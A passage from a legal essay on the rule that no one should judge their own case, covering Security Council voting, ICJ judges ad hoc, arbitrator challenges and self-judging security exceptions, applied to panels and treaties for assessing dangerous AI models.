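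Russia defends the veto as part of the UN's original design. Anna Evstigneeva, its deputy ambassador to the UN, said in October 2026 that the founders included the veto to take account of the permanent members' positions, and that others should stop presenting it as a defect (РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency, *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон*, 2026). This is historically correct, but the founders put the duty to abstain in the same sentence of the Charter as the veto.

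A better definition would still leave open who applies it. Under the *Namibia* opinion, the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. Permanent members have traditionally claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, and so over preliminary votes like this one. If that claim holds here, a permanent member can veto the finding that it is a party, and so judge its own case on whether it must abstain. The legal scholar Andreas Zimmermann argues that this second veto cannot apply here, because it would make the duty to abstain meaningless. Hans Kelsen wrote in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the duty is illegal and must not be counted. The Council has never tested either view. To do so, the other permanent members would have to disregard one member's veto, knowing that their own might later be disregarded.

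### The 2022 biological weapons complaint

The closest parallel in arms control to a dispute over dangerous AI is probably the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not specify the types or quantities. Each state therefore judges its own laboratories, and no inspectors check its judgment. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may then investigate. During the negotiations, a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations failed.

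Nobody used Article VI until 2022. In March of that year, just after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running at least 30 laboratories there and making diseases such as plague and anthrax more dangerous. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In September, 89 of the convention's members held a special meeting but reached no consensus. Russia then lodged its complaint under Article VI, with a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry.

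The Council voted on 2 November 2022. Russia and China voted for the draft; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the ten elected members abstained. So Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, both voted on whether to investigate. Ukraine, the other accused, was not on the Council. There is a strong case that both should have abstained, because the power to investigate disputes comes from Article 34 of the Charter, which is in Chapter VI, and Russia's draft contained none of the language of Chapter VII. Neither government raised the point. The United States could have abstained at no risk and challenged Russia to do the same, but that would have set a precedent for disputes in which it needed its veto.

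The table recounts the vote, with China in favour throughout. The figures are votes for, against and abstaining.

| How the other members vote | Russia and the US vote | Russia and the US abstain |
|---|---|---|
| As they did in 2022 | 2–3–10, fails | 1–2–12, fails |
| All ten elected members in favour | 12–3–0, fails on US, British and French vetoes | 11–2–2, fails on British and French vetoes |
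| All ten elected members in favour, Britain and France abstaining | 12–1–2, fails on the US veto | 11–0–4, passes |

Abstention would not have changed the result. Russia's draft fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, and would have fallen eight short if Russia had abstained. The ten elected members held back, and several of them, including Mexico and Norway, said that Russia had not produced credible evidence. Even if Russia had convinced all ten, Britain and France could still have blocked the inquiry, because they were not parties and the duty to abstain would not have applied to them. That duty decides the result only in the narrow case in the table's last row, where the evidence is convincing and the accused power's allies will not protect it. An inquiry would be most worth having in that case.

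Abstention would have left two other problems. Russia's commission would have consisted of all fifteen Council members, so the accuser and the accused would both have sat on the inquiry even after abstaining from the vote. And if an inquiry found a violation, the Council would need Chapter VII to impose sanctions, which the guilty state could veto. An AI treaty that sent complaints to the Security Council would have all of these problems.

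### A general principle of law?

The International Court of Justice can apply treaties, custom and "general principles of law", which are roughly the rules that national legal systems share. The own-case rule, as applied to courts, is among the strongest candidates for such a principle because of its long history in Roman, English and American law. How strictly international courts apply it to their own judges is a separate question.

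The evidence is much thinner for political bodies. The Mosul opinion is the strongest evidence, but even there the Court could rely on Article 15 of the Covenant. In the Security Council, the duty to abstain comes from the Charter's text and extends no further than that text. Critics of the veto complain about its use under Chapter VII, but the argument for a legal duty to abstain is almost always about Chapter VI. If the own-case rule bound the Council independently of the Charter, the omission of Chapter VII from the Charter's duty to abstain would not matter so much. The omission also suggests that states can contract out of the rule when they set up a political body, much as the English Parliament can override it with clear enough words.

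It is less certain whether the rule applies when a treaty does not mention it. An English court would presume that it does. The Permanent Court did much the same in 1925, for a body that had to settle one dispute between two named parties, and another court might well follow it on similar facts. In other situations, practice has supported the members who rejected the comparison with a court in 1951. The rule can help a court interpret a treaty that already gives a political body something like a judge's job, but it probably does not bind political bodies in general unless a treaty says so. States that want the members of a new AI body to stand aside in their own cases would have to write that into its voting rules and specify who decides whether a member is a party.

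## How do international courts and tribunals treat judges with a tie to a party?

The Permanent Court had a British judge but no Turkish one when it gave the Mosul opinion. In 1927 the Court changed its rules so that states could appoint a judge of their choice when it gave advice about an existing dispute. *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Schwebel, 1999) quotes a report in which a committee of the Court's judges had called the representation of the parties on the bench "the fundamental problem" of international courts. The International Court of Justice, which replaced the Permanent Court in 1946, has continued to let each side have a judge.

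### A judge for each side

Three articles of the International Court of Justice's Statute deal with judges who have a tie to a case. Article 17 bars judges from any case in which they have already taken part as a lawyer for one of the parties, as a member of another court or a commission of enquiry, "or in any other capacity". The Permanent Court of International Justice's Statute had barred judges only if they had taken an "active part", and the drafters dropped the word "active" in 1945. Under Article 24, a catch-all, a judge who sees "some special reason" not to sit tells the Court's President, and the President can also raise the matter. If the two disagree, the Court decides.

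Under Article 31 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, judges who share a party's nationality "retain their right to sit", so a French judge may hear a case against France. The other side may then choose a judge ad hoc, who sits for that one case and has the same vote as the other judges. If neither side has a national on the bench, each may choose a judge ad hoc. States with the same interest must share one. The House of Lords was stricter in *Pinochet*, where it set aside its first decision because of Lord Hoffmann's unpaid post at a charity.

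This arrangement balances partiality on one side with equal partiality on the other instead of removing it. The Court has fifteen elected judges. If neither party has a national on the bench and each appoints a judge ad hoc, seventeen judges sit. If the two judges ad hoc vote for the states that appointed them, their votes cancel out and the fifteen elected judges decide the case.

Even when a judge withdraws from a case involving their own country, that country can still appoint a replacement. *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Brower and Lando, 2020) lists three cases in which elected judges from Germany, France and Russia withdrew from their own countries' disputes. Each country then appointed a former member of the Court as the replacement.

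The drafters of 1920 could have made the parties equal by taking national judges off the bench. They did not, partly because some of them thought it impossible to find people prepared to "denationalize themselves" (Mao 2019, *Impartiality in International Adjudication*). Lord Phillimore, the British member of the drafting committee, argued that national judges would protect their countries' interests and help the Court understand unfamiliar legal systems. Later writers added that a national judge can make sure the judgment answers the losing side's arguments, so that the loser at least knows the Court understood them.

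These reasons match two of Hobbes's three arguments. Judges ad hoc make the parties equal and give each a reason to trust the result. Many lawyers have objected that they do nothing about bias, including Hersch Lauterpacht, who admired the Mosul opinion. The Statute awkwardly requires judges ad hoc to promise to be impartial, although their seats exist because states doubt that national judges will be impartial.

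Brower and Lando reply that judges ad hoc make the Court as a whole look more impartial. States increasingly choose former elected judges and sometimes choose foreigners, and the UN has elected several judges ad hoc to permanent seats. Their argument is mainly about how the Court looks to states, so it could be correct even if every judge ad hoc voted for the state that chose them. Brower was a judge ad hoc when their article appeared, and Lando worked for the Court.

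*Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism* (2022) proposes that elected judges refrain from sitting in their own countries' cases. That would not be enough on its own, because Article 31 would let the country appoint a judge ad hoc instead. The country would also have to forgo that right, as Costa Rica did in a case against Nicaragua that ended in 2009.

In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that judges should not sit in cases that individuals bring against the judge's own country, and that states could no longer appoint ad hoc judges in such cases. Ad hoc judges had never balanced the bench in these cases, because the state could appoint one but the victim could not. The European Court of Human Rights hears the same kind of complaint and still seats the judge elected for the accused state, partly because that judge knows the state's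 law.

### Who rules on a challenge?

South Africa brought the first important challenges to judges of the International Court of Justice. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued it for imposing apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. South Africa objected to Luis Padilla Nervo, a Mexican judge who had dealt with the territory as his country's delegate at the UN. In March 1965 the Court rejected the objection by eight votes to six.

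Another judge, Sir Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, did not sit in the case. Ethiopia and Liberia had once named him as their judge ad hoc, although he never served in that role, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, reportedly told him that he should not sit. In 1966 the Court split seven to seven, and Spender's casting vote dismissed the claims. The two judges ad hoc had each voted for the side that chose them, so their votes cancelled out, as intended, and Zafrulla Khan's absence probably decided the case.

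The Security Council later asked the Court for an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in the territory. This time South Africa objected to Padilla Nervo, to Zafrulla Khan, who was now President, and to Platon Morozov, a Soviet judge. All three had worked on the question as diplomats at the UN. The Court rejected the first two objections unanimously and the one to Morozov by ten votes to four. The International Court of Justice (1971) found no reason to depart from its 1965 decision. In its view, representing a government at the UN does not count as taking part in the case under Article 17.

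South Africa also asked to appoint a judge ad hoc, and the Court refused by ten votes to five. South Africa could therefore neither remove the three judges it distrusted nor add one of its own. The Court then held, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, so removing all three judges would not have changed the result.

The best-known challenge came in 2004, after the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel objected to Judge Nabil Elaraby because he had worked on the conflict as an Egyptian diplomat and legal adviser, and had discussed it in an interview with an Egyptian newspaper in August 2001, shortly before his election. In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), the Court decided by thirteen votes to one that he could sit. The Court noted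 that he had done the diplomatic work for his government, most of it many years before the wall became an issue, and that he had said nothing about the wall itself in the interview.

In his dissenting opinion, Buergenthal (2004) accepted that Article 17, read strictly, did not cover Elaraby, but thought the article was only one expression of a wider duty of fairness. He objected to an interview that Elaraby had given in a private capacity, which touched on arguments the Court was likely to hear. He did not question Elaraby's integrity, but thought the interview created an appearance of bias, and cited the maxim from *Sussex Justices* that justice must be seen to be done. An English court would probably have taken his approach. The majority considered a much narrower issue, whether Elaraby had already acted or spoken on the particular question before the Court.

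The Court itself rules on such challenges. Under Article 17 it settles "any doubt", and no higher body can review its decision. The challenged judge does not vote, which is stricter than the practice of the United States Supreme Court, where each justice normally decides alone whether to withdraw.

The International Court of Justice's procedure for disqualifying judges is less strict than it looks. The Court's order on Morozov (1971) lists fourteen judges. Two of them, Zafrulla Khan and Padilla Nervo, faced nearly the same objection as Morozov, so a ruling that diplomatic work disqualified him would have cast doubt on their own places. Many members of the Court are former diplomats or government lawyers, which gives them a common interest in a lenient reading of Article 17. This interest is much weaker than a party's, and it would be going too far to say that the procedure breaks the own-case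 rule. But it does let judges who might be disqualified themselves decide what disqualifies a judge.

### How national judges vote

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo 2005) is the standard study of national bias on the Court. It compares judges with one another, because lawyers disagree about what the right answer in a case is. Unbiased French and Brazilian judges may read a treaty differently, but over many cases the French judge should be no more likely than the Brazilian to vote for France.

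Posner and de Figueiredo's draft of August 2004 covers the 56 cases since 1946 in which the judges voted on questions of substance. Judges voted for a party about half the time when they had no connection to it, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it was their own country. Posner and de Figueiredo noted that this might be harmless because the home judges' votes could cancel out, so they also looked at judges whose countries were not involved. Those judges favoured states about as wealthy as their own. The draft also reported strong evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems, but the published abstract does not list this among the strong findings.

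*An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) repeated this analysis on 18 cases decided between 2005 and 2016. Of the 35 judges with a tie to a party, 33 were judges ad hoc.

| | Voted for the applicant | Voted for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Judges tied to that party | 15 of 17 (88%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Judges tied to neither party | 119 of 235 (51%) | 116 of 235 (49%) |

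Only four of the 35 voted against their own side, and in all four cases the Court was unanimous. So no judge in the sample voted against their own side when another judge supported it. One of the four is a doubtful exception. Ma and Guo count Ukraine's appointee as voting against Ukraine because the whole Court agreed to draw a single maritime boundary with Romania, but Ukraine had also wanted a single boundary, in a different place.

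That example shows a weakness in both studies, which have to count each judge as voting for one side even though many judgments give something to both. The votes are also not independent, because judges in the same case hear the same evidence, and 18 cases is a small sample. These problems seem unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 40 percentage points.

The figures cannot show why these judges vote as they do. A judge may be loyal to the state, or the state may have picked someone who already agreed with it. Nicolas Valticos, who served as a judge ad hoc, wrote that people accept the job only if they broadly share the government's views. An older study by Il Ro Suh, which Ma and Guo cite, also suggests that states select judges who already agree with them. Between 1922 and 1967, about 91 per cent of judges ad hoc voted for the government that had appointed them, against about 70 per cent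 of elected judges whose own country was a party. The cause affects the remedy, because secure tenure might help a judge who feels pressure to be loyal but would not change the mind of one chosen for their opinions.

Researchers disagree more about judges whose tie to a party is looser than nationality, such as a shared bloc or language. Edith Brown Weiss found no lasting regional, political or economic blocs in 1987, but Posner and de Figueiredo objected that such studies lacked proper statistical controls. Ma and Guo then found that wealth had no effect, and that democracy had none once they took nationality into account. Judges did tend to favour respondents that shared their country's language, by 11 votes to 3, but not applicants that did.

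The newest study, *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025), revives the concern. It used the Court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a scale, and compared the result with how the judges' countries vote in the UN General Assembly. In both bodies, the main division was between states closer to the West and states opposed to it, and a country's UN votes helped predict which judges would side together and which parties they would favour. The study uses only votes on which the judges split, so it exaggerates how political the Court is overall. Its findings are still a problem for the use of judges ad hoc, because two partisan votes cancel out only if the remaining judges are neutral, and they may not be in the cases that divide them.

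### Arbitrators chosen by the parties

In arbitration, the parties choose much more of the bench. A typical tribunal has three members: each side appoints one, and the third presides. Posner and Yoo, in *A Theory of International Adjudication*, call such tribunals "dependent", because judges who displease the states will not get another case. Hobbes would have called the prospect of another appointment an unavoidable bribe, but Posner and Yoo regard this dependence as an advantage, since states will use and obey a tribunal only if it serves their interests.

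The clearest evidence on party-appointed arbitrators comes from disputes between foreign investors and states. In 2011 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment cases and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. But nobody dissented in more than three-quarters of the cases, so the loser's appointee usually signed the award. For *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave arbitration professionals an invented case and varied at random which side had supposedly appointed them. The participants tended to favour that side when dividing the legal costs. Since neither side had actually chosen them for their views, some of the bias seems to come from the appointment itself.

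Many investment cases take place under the ICSID Convention, a 1965 treaty that set up an arbitration centre at the World Bank. Article 57 lets a party challenge an arbitrator for a "manifest lack" of the required qualities, which include independent judgment. Under Article 58, the other arbitrators decide the challenge. If they split evenly, or if the party challenges a majority of the tribunal, the President of the World Bank decides as chairman of the centre's Administrative Council. Challenges rarely succeed. Fellow arbitrators first upheld one in 2014, in *Caratube v Kazakhstan*, nearly half a century after the Convention came into force. "Manifest" is a demanding standard, and arbitrators may not want to remove a colleague they will probably sit with again. Article 58 does at least send the hardest challenges to an outsider, which the International Court of Justice has no way to do.

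States also appoint arbitrators in disputes with each other. In December 2010 Mauritius began an arbitration against Britain over a marine reserve around the Chagos islands, which both countries claimed. Britain appointed Sir Christopher Greenwood, a British judge of the International Court of Justice who had advised the British government and represented it in court for many years. Mauritius challenged him, arguing that an appearance of bias was enough to disqualify him. In 2011 the other four arbitrators rejected the challenge. They held that tests from national courts and commercial arbitration did not automatically apply between states, and that Mauritius had to show justifiable grounds for doubting his independence or impartiality. His past work for Britain, which had not concerned Chagos, did not provide such grounds.

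In 2015 the tribunal split three to two in Britain's favour on whether it could consider who owned the islands. Greenwood sided with Britain and Mauritius's appointee did not, so their votes cancelled out and the other three arbitrators decided the point by two to one. All five, including Greenwood, found that Britain had broken the law of the sea in creating the reserve.

The dispute between Croatia and Slovenia over their border, including the Bay of Piran, shows how the balance between the parties' appointees can fail. Each country appointed one member of the tribunal, and they agreed on the other three. In July 2015 newspapers published recordings of Jernej Sekolec, Slovenia's appointee, telling a Slovenian official about the tribunal's private deliberations and discussing how to influence the other arbitrators. Sekolec and the official both resigned. Croatia's appointee also resigned,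 and Croatia withdrew from the arbitration. The tribunal's president appointed a Norwegian and a Swiss to the two vacant seats.

In 2016 the new tribunal found that Slovenia had broken the arbitration agreement, but that the arbitration could continue despite the breach. It issued its award in 2017. Croatia refused to accept the award, even though the tribunal by then consisted entirely of outsiders and was probably more impartial than the original one. Croatia may have refused because three of the arbitrators who ruled that the damage was repairable had sat with Sekolec.

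The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a code of conduct for investment arbitrators in 2023. The code still lets parties appoint arbitrators, but it bars arbitrators from discussing the case privately with the party that appointed them or revealing the deliberations, as Sekolec did. They must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their independence or impartiality, including their dealings with the parties over the previous five years. Unless the parties agree otherwise, arbitrators may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in a closely related case while they serve or for up to three years afterwards. The code applies when the parties adopt it or a treaty includes it.

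### Exclusion and balance on an AI panel

A panel deciding whether an AI model had crossed a risk threshold could exclude everyone with a stake, as the English courts do, or include both sides alongside a neutral majority, as the International Court of Justice does.

A rule excluding people with a stake must define a stake strictly enough to matter but still leave enough people to do the work. Employees and shareholders of the developer are easy to identify. Former employees, people whose research it funds and people who hope to work there are harder to identify, though waiting periods like UNCITRAL's might deal with some of them. Members would have to disclose their interests, since nobody can object to shares they do not know about. Somebody outside the panel should rule on objections, so that members do not judge one another. The shortage of experts could be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's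 finding on Mythos 5.1 relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, and a strict rule might exclude several of the people who understand the tests best.

The Permanent Court's Statute let the Court draw on such people's knowledge without giving them a vote. In labour cases, four technical assessors, chosen to give "a just representation of the competing interests", were to sit with the judges without voting. The Court never used the procedure. An AI panel could similarly let a developer's engineers explain a test and then send them out before it deliberated, which would also avoid a leak like Sekolec's.

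Partisan members balance each other only if they want opposite results. For example, a panel might have three neutral members, each of whom independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The panel decides by majority, and partisans always vote for their side.

| Members of the panel | Neutral votes needed to clear the model | Chance of clearing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
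| Three neutrals | 2 of 3 | 10% |
| Three neutrals, one partisan for the model and one against | 2 of 3 | 10% |
| Three neutrals, two partisans for the model | 1 of 3 | 49% |

When the partisans on a panel oppose each other, the odds are the same as if they had been excluded, and they may bring useful knowledge or make their side more willing to accept the result. A panel is far worse with partisans who want the same outcome than with no partisans.

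The biases of two rival powers might cancel out, since each has reason to be hard on the other's models. They would not cancel out if both powers wanted lenient thresholds or traded approvals. When a company's model comes before a panel in its own country, it is not obvious who should counterbalance the company. A competitor might want the model to fail, but any strict precedent would later apply to its own models. The people whom a dangerous model could harm are more reliably opposed to the company's interests, but they have no organisation to appoint a member for them, much like the individuals who faced a state's judge at the Inter-American Court.

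Balance also depends on neutrals whom neither side controls. In the Chagos case, the parties did not agree on the three remaining arbitrators, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal named them. An AI panel would need a similar outsider to name its neutrals, and would need to check that they did not all share a country, a funder or a former employer. The 10 per cent in the table assumes that the neutrals err independently, but Dyevre's findings suggest that even elected judges with no tie to either party tend to divide along their countries' political lines.

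## May a state decide for itself whether a security exception applies?

A state may be able to keep a model away from a panel of neutral experts by declaring the model a matter of national security. Most agreements on AI are likely to contain a security exception, because armed forces and intelligence agencies want the same technology that companies sell to the public. Whoever decides what the exception covers also decides how much of the agreement is binding. When a treaty leaves that decision to the state invoking the exception, lawyers call the provision a self-judging clause.

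Such a clause lets a state judge its own case with the other parties' consent. Unlike a litigant who waives an objection to a particular judge, a state that signs such a treaty gives up its objection years in advance, without knowing what the dispute will be about. The clause also gives states more power than Vattel did, because it makes a state's judgment in its own case binding on the other parties.

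### "Necessary" and "it considers necessary"

Much depends on a few words. The table compares five treaties.

| Treaty | Wording of the exception | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Nicaragua friendship treaty, 1956 | Measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests" | The court |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), Article XXI | Action "which it considers necessary", in listed circumstances such as war | The state judges necessity, and trade panels have judged the circumstances |
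| France–Djibouti convention on legal assistance, 1986 | A state may refuse a request that it "considers" likely to harm its essential interests | The state, if it acts in good faith |
| United States–Mexico–Canada trade agreement, Article 32.2 | Measures "it considers necessary", with no list of circumstances | The state, perhaps subject to good faith |
| United States–Peru trade agreement, 2006 | The same, with a footnote that a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | The state alone |

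The footnote in the Peru agreement shows that governments know how to exclude judicial review completely when they want to. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, likewise argues that if the GATT's members had wanted no review of security measures, they would have said so.

### Can a self-judging promise bind anyone?

Hersch Lauterpacht, by then the British judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), thought that a state could not decide this for itself. He took this view in *Norwegian Loans*, in which France sued Norway on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds. The bondholders wanted repayment in gold, which Norway's legislation had suspended. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction, as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Under the principle of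 reciprocity, Norway could use this reservation against France. Norway declared the dispute a domestic matter, and the Court dismissed the case on that ground without examining whether Norway was right.

Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but because he thought France's whole acceptance of its jurisdiction was invalid. The Court's Statute gives the Court the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, and France had tried to keep that power for itself. He also argued that a state which alone decides whether it has an obligation has not undertaken one. Almost anything a government does happens on its own territory or under its own laws, so it could call nearly any dispute domestic without obvious bad faith.

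In this opinion, Lauterpacht withdrew his 1953 view that a state must still use such a clause in good faith. He now thought a duty of good faith has legal meaning "only when room is left for an impartial finding" on whether the state has complied. The governments that used these reservations had deliberately left no room for such a finding. They promised that their own sense of propriety and their reputations would restrain them, which Lauterpacht regarded as a political rather than a legal assurance.

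He anticipated the objection that many treaties are binding even though no court can interpret them. He answered that the obligations in those treaties have a definite content, and neither side has to accept the other's reading. So an AI treaty without a tribunal could still create real obligations, while one with a broad self-judging clause might not.

The Court has never adopted Lauterpacht's view that such a reservation invalidates the whole acceptance. His argument is weaker against narrow clauses. If a state may decide for itself only about submarine technology, for example, its other promises still bind it. But an exception for "national security" is broad when the subject is AI, because governments can connect almost any advanced model to security, much as they could connect almost any dispute to domestic law.

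### How far the International Court of Justice will look

When a treaty's security exception uses only the word "necessary", the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides for itself whether the exception applies. In *Nicaragua v United States*, the ICJ (1986) had to apply the exception in the two countries' friendship treaty to the mining of Nicaragua's ports, attacks on its oil installations and a trade embargo. The judges contrasted the exception with the GATT's "considers necessary" and concluded that the United States' own opinion did not settle the matter. They asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable and whether the measures were necessary rather than merely useful.

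The United States lost on every measure. President Reagan did not formally find that Nicaragua was a threat until 1 May 1985, too late to justify mines laid in 1984. He imposed the embargo the same day, but the Court saw no evidence of how policies the United States had been criticising for four years had become a threat in May 1985. That reasoning is not conclusive, since a government may tolerate a threat for years before acting on it, but it shows how closely judges will examine a security claim if the treaty allows them to. The United States had withdrawn from the case by then, so it was not there to respond.

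*Djibouti v France* tested the other wording. In 2004, Djibouti asked France for its file on the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ accepted that the 1986 convention gave France "a very considerable discretion", but held that France had to exercise it in good faith. France therefore had to show that its reasons were of a kind the convention allowed and that the right authority had made the decision. It did not have to show that handing over the file would have done harm, and it won on this point.

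France lost on another point. The convention required reasons for any refusal, and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court said that even a bare reference to the security exception would not have been enough. A brief explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other side change its request to avoid the problem. Even so, France's failure to give reasons did not prevent it from relying on the exception.

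*Declaration of Judge Keith* (Keith 2008) agrees with the result but would have examined France's reasons more closely. The sensitive documents came to about 50 pages, and the defence minister had not opposed handing over part of the file, but the investigating judge never explained why she had to withhold all 35 volumes. Counsel for France told the Court the secrets ran through the whole file, but admitted he had not seen them. Keith asked whether France had used its power for the purpose the convention gave it, and thought it had not. He did not dispute France's view of its own security. His approach seems better because it can catch an excessive refusal without requiring judges to weigh military secrets.

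### The trade panels and the United States

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the GATT, first ruled on the security exception in 2019. Russia had stopped Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road and rail across the border between Ukraine and Russia. According to the panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), Russia argued that once it had invoked the exception, the panel could only record that fact.

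The panel disagreed and divided the exception in two. It treated the existence of a "war or other emergency in international relations" as a question of fact for the panel to decide, since the list of circumstances would be pointless if each state could decide for itself whether one applied. It left Russia to decide whether the measure was necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explained that the only limit on Russia's decision was good faith, which the panel reduced to "a minimum requirement of plausibility".

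In its most developed form, the good-faith test requires a state to say, at least roughly, which security interest it is protecting. That interest must not be an ordinary commercial one presented as a security interest, and the measure must be one that could plausibly protect it. The state still decides how serious the danger is, how much protection it wants and whether a milder measure would do.

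Russia passed the plausibility test because its relations with Ukraine in 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the transit bans and doubts that Russia acted in good faith. That doubt is reasonable, but a state can have both security and economic motives, and the test will rarely distinguish them.

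States can fail the test, though. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency, but could not see how refusing to prosecute the broadcaster protected Saudi security.

The United States lost at the earlier stage. It had put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium in 2018, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. MLex's *WTO panels find US steel and aluminum tariffs illegal* (2022) reports that the United States called its defence "self-judging" and "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal could rule on it. The panels rejected this argument, which was in substance the same as Russia's. 小林 (Kobayashi), in *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a commentary on the Japanese trade ministry's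 website, explains that the panels required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity and found none. They therefore did not need to decide whether the tariffs were necessary.

On the day of the rulings, the American trade office, USTR (2022), replied that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO could not review national security matters. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked every appointment for years. The appeal left the rulings pending, and the tariffs stayed. Johnson points out that appealing "into the void" has much the same effect as the old GATT system, under which a losing party could block a ruling against it.

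The United States now wants to change the rule openly. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. When a state invokes an exception, an adjudicator "would not review that invocation" and would only note it, according to the proposal's central sentence as quoted in a blog post, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

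The American position is partly reasonable. Three trade specialists in Geneva are poorly placed to decide whether a country is in danger, and they cannot see its intelligence. But the panels avoided most of that problem by letting the state judge whether its measures were necessary. They insisted on judging whether there was an emergency at all, which is usually public knowledge. The American reading would have protected the tariffs even if there had been no security reason for them.

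### The exclusions in existing AI law

The two main international instruments on AI both have security exclusions, and neither uses the words "it considers".

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. The word "exclusively" makes this an objective test. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the hospitals' use. The EU's founding treaties let a member state take measures "it considers necessary" for security in the arms trade, but since 1999 the Court of Justice has made states prove that they need them. A government that called an ordinary policing system a national security system would therefore run some risk of losing in court.

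The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, goes further and excludes national defence altogether. A party also need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights. This too is worded as an objective test, though "related to" is much looser than "exclusively". But the convention has no court of its own. Parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so in practice each will usually decide for itself what its exclusion covers. The European Court of Human Rights could review some of these decisions, but only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction and a human right is at stake.

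Whether a state may decide for itself therefore depends on who can review the decision as well as on the exception's wording. EU judges review a clause that looks self-judging, while the Council of Europe's clause looks reviewable but has no regular reviewer. The effect of a security exception in a future AI treaty will likewise depend partly on the treaty's chapter on disputes.

### A model that inspectors may not see

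Suppose a treaty lets inspectors test every large AI model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but exempts defence systems. One state refuses to let them test a model that its navy uses to plan submarine patrols. A company sells a version of the model, without the naval data, to chemical manufacturers. Another state complains to a tribunal.

Under a fully self-judging clause, the tribunal notes that the state has invoked the exception and closes the case. The inspectors see neither version. The complaining state can protest or leave the treaty. It can also start calling its own models defence systems and invoke the same exception, as Norway invoked France's own reservation against it in the Norwegian Loans case.

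Under a good-faith test, the state has to explain its decision. Submarine patrols are a real defence interest, and keeping inspectors away from the model could plausibly protect them, so the state would probably win. Judge Keith's approach might change that, because he would ask why the state could not hand over the commercial version and withhold the naval one, much as he asked about the other volumes of the Borrel file. If the state had no answer, it would have to decide again, but the tribunal would not order it to open the model to inspectors.

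Under full review, the tribunal asks whether the refusal is necessary. Thousands of customers already use the commercial version, so refusing to let inspectors test it is almost certainly unnecessary, and they would get access. The naval version is harder to judge because the tribunal would want to know whether inspectors could test it without learning about the patrols, and the state might refuse to provide the evidence. The tribunal could then decide on the evidence it had, as the ICJ did in *Nicaragua*, at the risk that the state would ignore the ruling.

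The result changes with the facts, as the next table shows.

| Who uses the model | Fully self-judging clause | Good-faith test | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the navy | No inspection | No inspection | No inspection, unless a safe method exists |
| The navy and commercial customers | No inspection | Probably none, but the state must give reasons | Inspection of the commercial version |
| Only commercial customers | No inspection | Inspection, if the tribunal learns the facts | Inspection |

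The good-faith test matters most in the last row, where the defence label is false. But it works only if the tribunal can discover that the navy does not use the model, which the state has a strong incentive to hide. A duty to give reasons at the time of the refusal, like the one France broke, would help, because a state that has already stated its reasons finds it harder to invent better ones later.

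The first row is more worrying. A model that only the navy uses could be as dangerous as any other if someone stole it, and it will probably escape inspection even under full review, because the treaty exempts all defence systems. Changing who decides whether the exemption applies does not help when the exemption is too wide. The drafters could instead exempt particular secrets, such as the patrol data, and let inspectors test the model in a way that does not reveal them. Some arms control treaties similarly let a host cover sensitive equipment during an inspection.

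## Does the rule bind those who write rules, or only those who judge cases?

Drafters decide how wide a treaty's exemption should be for every state that signs, while a tribunal decides whether a particular model falls under it. Legislatures, ministers and regulators have long written rules that affect themselves, and courts have mostly let them. If the own-case rule applies only to judging, a company that writes its own risk thresholds does not break it, however much it gains from them.

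### What courts ask of policy-makers

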